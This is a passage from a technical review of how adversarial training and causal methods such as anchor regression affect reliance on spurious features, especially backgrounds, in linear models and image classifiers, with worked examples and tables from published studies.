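The loss formula of Moayeri and colleagues applies here, because the clean predictor's error is independent of both features. With an ℓ2 budget ε and c₁ ≈ 0.798 as before, the worst-case losses are

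clean predictor: ½(1 + 2c₁ε + ε²)

causal predictor: 1 + 2c₁ε + ε²

The causal predictor's loss is exactly twice as high at every budget because its squared error and squared length are both twice as large. It also does worse at every budget under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

Retraining against these attacks doesn't move the weights towards the causal ones either. Under ℓ1 the two weights stay equal. Under ℓ2 the gauge's share of the squared weights rises from 50% towards 80%. Under ℓ∞ the rainfall weight falls first and reaches zero at a budget of about 0.64, after which the model uses only the gauge.

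Now suppose that someone replaces the gauge with one whose zero point differs by v. The clean predictor's error becomes 0.5 + v²/4, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. The causal predictor is therefore better once |v| exceeds √2. If the shift may be anything up to V, the weights with the lowest worst-case error are

( (1 + V²)/(2 + V²), 1/(2 + V²) )

| Largest gauge shift V | Best weights | Their worst error | Clean predictor's worst error | Causal predictor's error |
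|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| √2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.91 | 2.75 | 1 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 1 | No limit | 1 |

A measurement adversary could also shift the gauge reading by v, with the same effect on the error. The two adversaries' effects differ when they change rainfall. If u more rain falls, the river and the gauge both rise by u, and both predictors keep their usual error. If someone adds u to the rainfall record instead, the river does not change, so the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + u² and the clean predictor's only to 0.5 + u²/4. A predictor can safely rely on a cause when the cause itself changes, but the measurement of that cause is as easy to falsify as any other.

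Random measurement error has a similar effect to a deliberate attack. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows that independent errors of variance γ in every feature add γ(w₁² + … + w_d²) to the expected squared error, which is the ridge penalty. With γ = 1, the best weights for the river are about 0.29 on the rain and 0.43 on the gauge, so the gauge again gets more weight. Protecting against a shifted gauge also amounts to a squared-weight penalty, but only on the gauge's weight.

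### Anchor regression

Choosing that penalty by hand requires knowing which feature will shift. Anchor regression learns the penalty from training data that already contain some shifts. It needs an extra variable A, the anchor, which records the source of those shifts, such as the laboratory or the time period. Nothing else in the system may influence the anchor.

The method splits the prediction error Y − w·X into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder. It then chooses w to minimise

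average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part predicted by A)²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0 it ignores any error that varies with the anchor, and as γ grows it forces the error to be uncorrelated with the anchor.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this sum equals the highest expected squared error over a particular set of shifts. These shifts move the variables in the directions in which the anchor moved them during training and, with a single anchor, can be up to √γ times as large as its typical effect there. Suppose half the river data came from a gauge that reads 1 too high and half from one that reads 1 too low, and A records which gauge was used. Anchor regression then gives the weights in the table above with V = √γ. Ordinary least squares on the mixed data already gives (0.67, 0.33), the best weights for shifts up to 1.

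Their own example has a hidden variable H that affects both the feature and the target:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal weight on X is 1. Least squares gives 5/3, because X also carries information about H. At test time, a fixed shift t replaces A:

| Method | Weight on X | Error at t = 1, as in training | Error at t = √5 | Error at t = 4 |
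|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| Causal weight, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The setting γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5, and it still beats the causal weight for shifts up to about 3.5. Using the causal weight means accepting a higher worst-case error for these smaller shifts in exchange for protection against larger ones that may never occur.

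One can choose γ by deciding in advance how strong a shift to prepare for. For normally distributed data, γ also corresponds to a quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor, so one can instead choose which quantile to minimise. Minimising the 95% quantile means setting γ to about 3.84.

### When unlimited shifts lead to causal weights

*Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* (Meinshausen, 2018) and *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) connect causal inference with worst-case prediction. Bühlmann assumes that the adversary's changes do not act directly on Y or alter the mechanism by which the features produce Y. The relation between Y and its direct causes then stays the same under every permitted change, so a predictor with the causal weights always has the same error. If the changes are varied enough and have no size limit, every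 other predictor's error can grow without bound.

The river shows what "varied enough" means. Let the rainfall shift by u and the gauge by v. The prediction error then shifts by

(1 − w₁ − w₂)u − w₂v

Only the causal weights (1, 0) keep this at zero for all u and v. If only the rain shifts, however far, any weights that add up to 1 also keep it at zero. The best of these is the clean predictor, so there is no reason to prefer the causal weights in that case.

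Changes that act on Y directly can make the causal weights the wrong choice. Suppose a dam upstream releases water and raises the river by s. The causal predictor uses only the rain, so its error is 1 + s². The gauge registers the release, so the clean predictor's error is 0.5 + s²/4, which is lower for every s. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar case in which the hidden variable shifts, and the causal weight did worse than both least squares and anchor regression (γ = 0 or 5) at every shift size. When an anchor affects the target or a hidden variable directly, the weights for very large γ need not be causal. Bühlmann calls the features these weights select "diluted causal", meaning that they help to predict Y in a stable way under strong shifts, whether or not they cause it.

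Images raise a further difficulty because the label often causes the features. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of chest X-rays. The disease and hospital protocols both affect the image, but changing the image doesn't change the disease. No part of the image causes the label, so an adversary who can shift every feature without limit leaves the classifier no feature it can rely on. If the gauge is the only feature, for instance, its best weight under shifts of up to V is 2/(3 + V²), which tends to zero as V grows.

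For such data, a useful worst case has to exempt some features from change. For example, a bird classifier can rely on the bill if only backgrounds change from place to place. Knowing which features to exempt requires prior knowledge or data collected in several places, since an attack norm doesn't provide this information.

### Breaking the correlations of a robust model

Moayeri and colleagues tested how changed correlations affect adversarially trained regression models. In their five-feature design, each row of a matrix Q lists how one feature mixes the five underlying normal variables. They trained a "core" model on the two core features and a "total" model on all five, both against the same attack. They then added independent normal noise, with standard deviation s, to every entry in the spurious rows of Q. They set η to 0.25 and, for the ℓ∞ attack only, tripled the scale of the spurious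 features.

Before the shift, either model could have the lower loss, depending on the setting. The total model was consistently more vulnerable to the shift, as it had to be if it gave the spurious features any weight, because the shift adds no noise to the core model's inputs. The total model's squared error rises on average by 5s² times the sum of its squared weights on the spurious features.

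How much this matters depends on the budget. Minimising their loss formula for two ℓ2 budgets gives these squared errors without an attack:

| Budget | Model | Spurious share | Original correlations | Noise with s = 1, on average | Spurious features replaced by unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Total | 1% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | Core | 0% | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
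| 1.5 | Total | 11% | 1.54 | 1.65 | 1.77 |

At a budget of 1, the total model is less accurate even before the shift, since it gives up accuracy for a lower loss under attack. At 1.5 it stays ahead of the core model in every column. The core model's defence against such a strong attack is to shrink its weights from 1 to about 0.23, whereas the total model keeps about 0.31 on each core feature. Greater vulnerability to a shift therefore doesn't always mean a higher error after it. (The clean predictor, which ignores the spurious features and faces no attack here, has an error of 0.01 throughout.)

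The noise is also an odd way to break a correlation because, averaged over draws, it leaves the covariance between spurious and core features unchanged and weakens the correlation by adding variance. At s = 1, the average variance of a spurious feature rises from 1 to 6. The last column shows a cleaner break, where the spurious features keep their variance but have no connection with the core ones.

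### Causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability

Several papers trace adversarial vulnerability to spurious features or to something close to them.

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the causes of an image into the label, factors that someone could manipulate, and everything else. For a handwritten digit, the manipulable factors include its position and rotation, and the rest includes the writer's style. An attack changes the manipulable factors but doesn't change the label. They argue that overfitting to such nuisance factors makes networks easy to fool. In one of their tests, training on digits shifted in one direction improved accuracy on that shift but reduced it on shifts in the other direction.

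*CausalAdv*, a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, divides the causes of an image into content and style, where style covers the nuisance factors. Style is independent of content, and only content affects the label, so style alone gives no information about the label. The two become associated only once the image is known, and the paper uses "spurious correlation" to mean this conditional association. For example, suppose the recorded brightness of a bird is the paleness of its plumage plus the strength of the light. The light is unrelated to the species, but if the recorded brightness is high and the light was weak, the plumage must be pale.

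Moayeri and colleagues use "spurious" in almost the opposite sense, for features that are correlated with the target on their own but add no information about it once the core features are known.

*CausalAdv* writes the probability of a label given an image as an average over possible styles. It argues that an imperceptible perturbation can hardly change the style, so the perturbation must change the relation between label and image within each style. It then concludes that vulnerability comes from the association between label and style. This conclusion doesn't follow, because if there were only one possible style, the formula would still place the whole effect of the attack in the relation between label and image within that style, even though the label could have no association with style.

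The experiments support the method better than the diagnosis. The method adds terms to the loss used in ordinary adversarial training, including one for predicting the label from an estimate of style. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this addition raised accuracy under a standard 20-step attack from 51.9% to 54.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.6% to 80.4%. These tests did not change any correlation between labels and backgrounds, so they do not show how the method affects reliance on backgrounds.

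Other causal accounts use different definitions. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, say that researchers disagree about where adversarial examples come from. They treat the proposed explanations, including non-robust features, as possible confounders. Their "causal features" are the parts of a network's internal representation that lead to the right label despite an attack, which is close to the usual meaning of robust features. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) also uses causal inference to separate robust from non-robust features. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) criticizes earlier causal defences for needing extra supervision or complicated causal graphs, or for running parallel to existing forms of adversarial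 training.

### How far the two views conflict

The two views are compatible if one concerns faint spurious patterns and the other large, visible ones. Otherwise, how much they conflict depends on the direction of the claimed link between spurious features and vulnerability. One version, that relying on spurious features makes a model vulnerable, implies that robust models don't rely on them. Moayeri and colleagues say this conflicts with their finding that robust models rely more on backgrounds. The claim can hold only for spurious features that a small perturbation can alter.

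The other version, that all vulnerability comes from spurious features, is also false. The earlier plumage example is one counterexample, and the clean predictor in the five-feature regression is another. That predictor gives the spurious features no weight, but an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 still raises its squared error from 0.01 to 0.62. Robust models that use backgrounds are not counterexamples, because this version doesn't imply that every spurious feature causes vulnerability.

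## Tests on image classifiers

The linear theorems suggest, but do not prove, that a deep network trained against small changes to its pixels will depend more on large, visible patterns, which often include the background. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that Moayeri and colleagues published in 2022 alongside their regression theory.

### What carries over from the linear theory

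A small perturbation δ to an image changes a deep network's score for a class by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels at that image. An adversary with budget ε can therefore shift the score by about ε‖g‖*. In a linear model g equals w for every image, but in a deep network it differs from one image to the next, and the approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows.

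Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, measured the ℓ1 norm of g, the dual norm for an ℓ∞ attack. They used a ResNet18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. ℓ∞ training cut the norm to 2.4% of its value under ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and to 1.9% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of the large ImageNet collection. This reduction in real networks closely matches the effect of the dual-norm penalty in linear classifiers.

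Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, looked for a similar link using ordinary penalties. They penalised the squared weights of a CIFAR-10 network one layer at a time. Under a one-step attack, the network had 36.4% accuracy when the penalty was on the first layer, and 11% to 18% when it was on any one of the five later layers. Penalising the gradient g gave the highest accuracy, 51.2%.

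The predictions about spurious features are harder to apply to neural networks. The linear theory gives every feature a fixed role, but the same pixel can show a wing in one photograph and a lake in the next. A network's equivalent of a background feature is a pattern that many layers compute from many pixels, and its covariance with the other patterns is unknown.

The final layer is closer to the theory because in most image classifiers it is a linear classifier. Its inputs are the outputs of the layers below (2,048 numbers in the 50-layer ResNet50). Researchers often freeze those lower layers, called the feature extractor, and fit only a new final layer to a new task, which is a linear problem.

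The formulas for robust weights still don't apply directly to the final layer, because a budget measured in pixels does not become a simple norm limit on the extractor's outputs. If the final layer trains on unaltered images, that step has no adversary. The extractor can still change the outcome by making the core feature noisier. Suppose a core and a spurious feature both have mean 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the core feature and 1 in the spurious one. The clean weights are then 4 and 1, and the spurious share is 6%. If a robust extractor discards fine detail and doubles the noise in the core feature, the weights become equal, the spurious share rises to 50%, and accuracy falls from 98.7% to 92.1%.

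How one fits the last layer also matters. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), refitting only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds, with very little loss of accuracy on the original pictures. Evidently, the unchanged extractor already held enough information about the objects, and part of the reliance came from the last layer's weights.

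### The twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues took two architectures, ResNet18 and ResNet50. For each they used networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with five budgets per norm, plus one ordinary network as a baseline. That makes twenty robust networks, one for each setting. Their accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was:

| ℓ2 budget | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | ℓ∞ budget | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
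|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 75.8% | None | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% | 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% |

The two norms are hard to compare because their budgets measure different things. Moayeri and colleagues point out that networks in the same row have similar accuracy, which suggests that they lost about the same amount of accuracy in becoming robust. Matching them by accuracy is reasonable, but as in the linear examples, matching the budgets differently could change which norm looks worse.

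### New photographs and corrupted photographs

The first test compares two kinds of change. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage affects both object and background, so objects still appear with the same kinds of backgrounds as in training. ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that paid workers took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, positions and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

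Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on the new pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet, to allow for the robust networks' lower accuracy. The ratio was roughly the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for the robust networks on ObjectNet. They conclude that adversarial training makes networks cope worse with a new setting only when that setting breaks spurious correlations.

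The comparison is a good idea, but the ratio is a weak control because it can fall even when networks lose the same number of percentage points. If every network lost 40 points on ObjectNet, the ordinary ResNet50 would fall from 75.8% to 35.8% and keep 47% of its accuracy, while the one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 would fall from 56.1% to 16.1% and keep 29%. The steady ratio on ImageNet-C makes it less likely that lower starting accuracy explains the drop in the ratio, but doesn't rule it out, because training against small pixel changes may itself affect accuracy on noisy and blurred images.

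ObjectNet varies rotation and viewpoint as well as background. Moayeri and colleagues treat all three as spurious, but a chair seen from above has a different outline, and the outline is surely part of what makes it recognisable as a chair. A network that had come to rely more on outlines could do badly on ObjectNet even if it ignored backgrounds completely.

### Noise on the object or on the background

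The second test locates the reliance more directly. If noise over the background costs a network more accuracy than noise over the object, the network depends more on the background. Moayeri and colleagues used two data sets that mark which part of each picture is which:

- RIVAL10 has ten broad classes, drawn from 20 ImageNet classes, and outlines of the objects. The networks need a new final layer for this task, fitted on frozen features.
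- Salient ImageNet-1M covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks core regions with soft-edged masks. The networks run on it as they are.

On both, the score is the difference between the two drops in accuracy, adjusted for how well the network tolerates noise in general. A lower score means the network is less sensitive to the object relative to the rest of the picture.

Under ℓ2 training, both scores fell as the budget grew. Under ℓ∞ training, only the RIVAL10 score fell. Moayeri and colleagues link this difference between the datasets to their result that models trained with ℓ∞ perturbations use spurious features only when the scale of those features is large enough. They argue that a small perturbation is enough to make a background suggest a wrong class among the 1,000 in Salient ImageNet-1M, but that a larger one is needed in RIVAL10, which has ten classes with very different backgrounds.

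They call this a conjecture, and they did not measure the scale of any feature. In their appendix, they give a slightly different explanation, that the diversity of the pictures weakens the correlation between background and class. The linear condition for ℓ∞ attacks contains the product of scale and correlation, so this experiment could not separate their effects. The two data sets also differ in their masks and in whether the network has a new final layer, and either difference might matter.

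### Swapped backgrounds

The third group of tests replaces the background. ImageNet-9 contains part of ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes, with each object pasted onto a new background. One version uses a background from another picture of the same class, and the other uses a random background. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Because both involve pasting, the gap isolates the effect of a misleading background fairly well.

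Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Moayeri and colleagues also express the gap as a fraction of the accuracy with same-class backgrounds, which was 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for the one with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

For Waterbirds, they froze each extractor and fitted a new final layer to the usual training set. They then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures. The gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten ℓ2 networks and for six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. (Clarysse and colleagues used Waterbirds for a different question, with random backgrounds.)

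The ℓ2 result is consistent. The ℓ∞ counts, five out of ten and six out of ten, are about what one would expect if adversarial training had no systematic effect. However, Moayeri and colleagues report that the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget on both benchmarks. If that holds among the ℓ∞ networks, small budgets may have reduced reliance on the background and large ones increased it, and counting networks would not show this.

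The researchers repeated the tests on WideResNet50, a version with wider layers, for all ten combinations of norm and budget. The absolute background gap at an ℓ2 budget of 5 was 50% larger than the baseline's, but some ℓ∞ networks again seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary one did. Comparisons of ordinary networks with ℓ2 networks (budget 3) for five other architectures (ShuffleNet, MobileNet, VGG, DenseNet and ResNeXt) also supported the main findings.

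Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain such a reduction. In their regression model, the clean predictor already gives no weight to the spurious features, so adversarial training can't reduce its reliance on them. An ordinary ResNet50 does use backgrounds, since it loses 9.7% of its accuracy when they are random. The later classification models fit this case better because their clean predictor uses both kinds of feature, and ℓ∞ training can lower the spurious share. It is unknown whether these networks meet the conditions for that.

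The linear theory also suggests why ℓ2 training might favour backgrounds more than ℓ∞ training does. Suppose every pixel in both the object and the background shifts by the same amount between two classes. An ℓ∞ adversary can then cancel either region with the same budget, but an ℓ2 adversary needs a larger budget for the larger region. Cancelling the background takes 1.7 times the ℓ2 budget needed for the object if the object fills a quarter of the picture, and 3.9 times if it fills a sixteenth.

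The effect would then depend on the object's size. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) use bounding boxes to estimate that objects fill about half of an ImageNet picture on average, in which case neither the object nor the background has an advantage. So ℓ2 training should increase reliance on the background mainly when the object is small. The 2022 paper doesn't report results by object size.

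### A colour cue that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a spurious cue can make a network more robust. They tinted the CIFAR-10 pictures by raising one colour channel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. They made most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the last five greener, and gave a minority the opposite tint. In the strongest version they describe, 95% of the pictures had the usual tint for their class. They then trained ResNet18s on these pictures from scratch, without an adversary.

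The test pictures had the same mix of tints as the training pictures, so networks trained with a stronger cue were more accurate on them. These networks were also more accurate under attack, and the advantage of the strongest cue over the weakest was up to four times as large under attack as without one.

The size of the tint explains much of this. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, so an adversary with that budget can remove only an eighth of the tint. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, so the tint has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √1,024 = 8. The tint is a robust spurious feature, like the open water in the bird photographs. It also separates some of the pairs that look most alike, because cats, cars and aeroplanes are in the first half of the CIFAR-10 classes and dogs, trucks and ships are in the second. An adversary who wants the network to mistake a cat for a dog therefore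 has to overcome the tint as well.

A second version changed the lighting, multiplying all pixel values by 1.25 or 0.75, and gave the same result. In a third, they fine-tuned networks from the suite separately on the two versions of ImageNet-9, then attacked each network with the norm and budget it had originally trained against. Backgrounds that matched the class raised accuracy for every network, and nearly always by more under attack than without one.

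These experiments show that spurious correlations do not always make a network easier to attack. They do not test whether adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues, because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained normally and the correlation held throughout.

### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Robust networks are less accurate overall. The ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classifies 56.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 75.8% for the ordinary one. Perhaps any network that recognises objects poorly relies more on the background, whether or not adversarial training is the cause.

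Summarising the original ImageNet-9 study, Fatima and colleagues report that more accurate ordinary networks relied less on backgrounds. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. For example, if an ordinary network scored 90% with same-class backgrounds and 81% with random ones, and a robust network scored 70% and 62%, the robust network would lose fewer points (8 against 9) but a larger fraction of its accuracy (11.4% against 10%). Moayeri and colleagues suggest that some absolute gaps may have shrunk because the networks had less accuracy to lose.

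Someone choosing between an ordinary and a robust ResNet50 can ignore this objection, because they only need to know how each will behave when backgrounds change, not why. The objection matters for the theory, which attributes the difference in behavior to the adversary rather than to poor accuracy in general. But the two causes are hard to separate. In the example with the doubled noise, losing core detail both lowers accuracy and raises the spurious share, so adjusting for accuracy would remove part of the effect being measured.

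A fairer test would compare robust networks with ordinary ones of the same accuracy. The suite contains some near matches: the ordinary ResNet18 reaches 69.8%, and the ResNet50s with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 reach 70.4% and 69.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in depth, but if the robust ones still had larger background gaps, accuracy would be an unlikely explanation.

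A second research group has produced some independent evidence. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, collected photographs that contain a spurious feature of an ImageNet class but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car. There are 75 such pictures for each of 100 classes. The score is the chance that a network assigns a higher class probability to a randomly chosen real example than to a randomly chosen decoy. A perfect score is 1, and lower scores mean more reliance on the spurious feature. (EfficientNet, in the last two rows, is another family of image networks.)

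| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 that helped to select the pictures | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet50 from another group (ℓ2) | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| Ordinary ResNet101 | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| EfficientNet B7, ordinary training | 84.9% | 0.834 |
| EfficientNet B7, adversarial examples in training | 85.1% | 0.826 |

The two robust networks score far below the ordinary ResNet50, as the hypothesis predicts. But the ordinary network is over 23 points more accurate, and its training recipe probably differed in other ways, since the ordinary ResNet50 in the other 2022 study reaches only 75.8%. A network that gives low probabilities to real hummingbirds will also get a low score, even if bird feeders affect it no more than they affect other networks.

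The selection of the pictures also puts the first robust network at a disadvantage. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked candidate photographs by how strongly they activated a spurious component of that network, and kept decoys that at least two of four networks, including that one, assigned to the class. The second robust network took no part in the selection and scored almost as low, which reduces this concern, though two robust networks may well respond to the same features.

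Accuracy alone does not determine the score, since the ResNet101 is more accurate than the ResNet50 but scores 0.1 lower. The last two rows suggest that training on adversarial examples need not lower the score if accuracy stays high. However, the comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack, so the EfficientNet trained this way may be far less robust than the two robust ResNets.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried a repair to the final layer that needs no retraining. It removes the positive contribution that each known spurious component makes to the logit for its class. This removed a good part of the first robust network's reliance on spurious features, raising its score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowering its accuracy by 0.6 points. The ordinary ResNet50's score rose by only 0.009. They had found the components in the robust network, so the repair could be expected to help that network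 most.

### Fewer pixels and more shape

Adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attack penalizes the ℓ1 norm of a linear classifier's weights, so the classifier drops weak features. In *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a few features similarly dominate a network's predictions after ℓ∞ training, and that they dominate more as the attack budget increases.

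The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unevenly pixels influence a classifier's prediction. It is 0 if all pixels matter equally and close to 1 if nearly all the influence comes from a single pixel. Chen and colleagues estimated each pixel's influence and found that ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the coefficient from 0.544 to 0.933 on ImageNet-100, but only from 0.530 to 0.666 on CIFAR-100.

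Duan and colleagues then covered the most influential pixels or added noise to them, and the ℓ∞ networks failed easily. Chen and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet-100 that covering these pixels hurt the ℓ∞ network more than the ordinary one, and even adding noise to randomly chosen pixels had this effect. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞ network withstood damage to its most influential pixels better than the ordinary network did, despite its higher Gini coefficient. Concentration is therefore a risk in some settings but does not reliably indicate fragility.

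Robustness does not seem to require this sparsity either. Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the gradient g towards its direction in an ordinary network. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the Gini coefficient, which measures sparsity, to about 0.7 at the strongest setting, and accuracy under adversarial attack dropped by only about two points. With noise on the most influential pixels, the method cut the error rate from around 70% to around 10%.

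These results don't show whether the few important pixels belong to the object. With independent noise, a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack keeps the features whose means exceed the attack budget, whether they are core or spurious. Similarly, the small patch that a network relies on might be a beak or a strip of shoreline. This may be one reason the ℓ∞ results on backgrounds are mixed.

Santos and colleagues did check where the influential pixels lie, and their results suggest the opposite of those from the 2022 suite. They outlined the object by hand in 1,200 pictures from STL-10, another ten-class collection. They then computed the average influence of a pixel inside and outside the outline, using six estimation methods and three architectures. For five of the six methods, the ratio of object influence to background influence was higher in the adversarially trained networks. They note that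 this might contradict an earlier RIVAL10 study by Moayeri and other co-authors, which they criticise for giving no estimates of uncertainty.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. One of the study's two training attacks, the fast gradient sign method, is an ℓ∞ attack, and the other presumably is too, since it has the same numerical budget. The 2022 suite showed no consistent increase in background reliance for that norm. A per-pixel average also ignores area. If the object fills a fifth of the picture and each of its pixels has twice the influence of a background pixel, the background as a whole still has twice the influence of the object. The study also didn't change any backgrounds, so it measures where a network is sensitive but not what happens when a correlation breaks.

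Santos and colleagues also cite Zhang and Zhu, who found that adversarially trained networks depend less on texture and more on shapes and contours. This is consistent with the linear case, since small changes easily erase fine texture but not a strong outline. However, the distinction between texture and shape is different from the one between object and background. A bird's plumage is a texture and the treeline behind it is a shape, so a network could become more sensitive to shape and also more dependent on backgrounds.

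### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the twenty-network comparison, or run it on adversarially trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) or on models that combine images and text. Fatima and colleagues cite the 2022 finding without testing it. The numbers above therefore apply only to convolutional networks of that time. Recent studies measure spurious reliance in newer models, but they don't compare adversarial with ordinary training.

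In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removed one patch at a time from ImageNet pictures and recorded the effect on the prediction. The study compared supervised training, which uses labels, with self-supervised training, which doesn't. The training method substantially affected how much the models relied on spurious features, even when the architecture was the same. Adversarial training could plausibly affect this reliance in transformers too, but these results don't show whether it would increase or reduce it.

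Fatima and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects of different sizes onto other backgrounds. One model they tested was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that uses pairs of images and captions. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, the model's accuracy was 71.3% on the original background and 46.4% on a random one. When the object filled a sixteenth, accuracy fell to 44.8% and 7.2%. An ordinary ResNet50 showed much the same pattern, so the newer training method had not removed the dependence on backgrounds.

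CLIP models can also classify pictures without a trained final layer, by matching each picture to the names of the classes. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models used this way are less easily misled by spurious features than linear classifiers trained on their image features, but more easily misled by ambiguous class names and text inside the picture. In the Waterbirds test of 2022, every network had a newly fitted linear layer, so the gaps the test measured may partly reflect that layer.

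Accuracy alone doesn't prove whether a classifier used the object in an image or the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which compares 18 versions of CLIP, shows that CLIP can label a water ouzel correctly because of the water around it, and can mistake a jaguar for a cheetah while responding mainly to the animal.

Larger models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on such patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped with unseen patterns but lowered overall performance.

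*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports the most recent Waterbirds results, measured as accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst. Without any training on the data set, CLIP reached 31.5% and the image-text model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6%, even with an instruction to ignore the background. CLIP's low figure may also reflect a general preference for one label, since it was right on only 60% of all the pictures. An ordinarily trained ResNet50 reached 74.9%, but only 33.4% when the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds. In that case, pasting the birds onto other backgrounds during training raised accuracy to about 92%. The paper did not test adversarial training.
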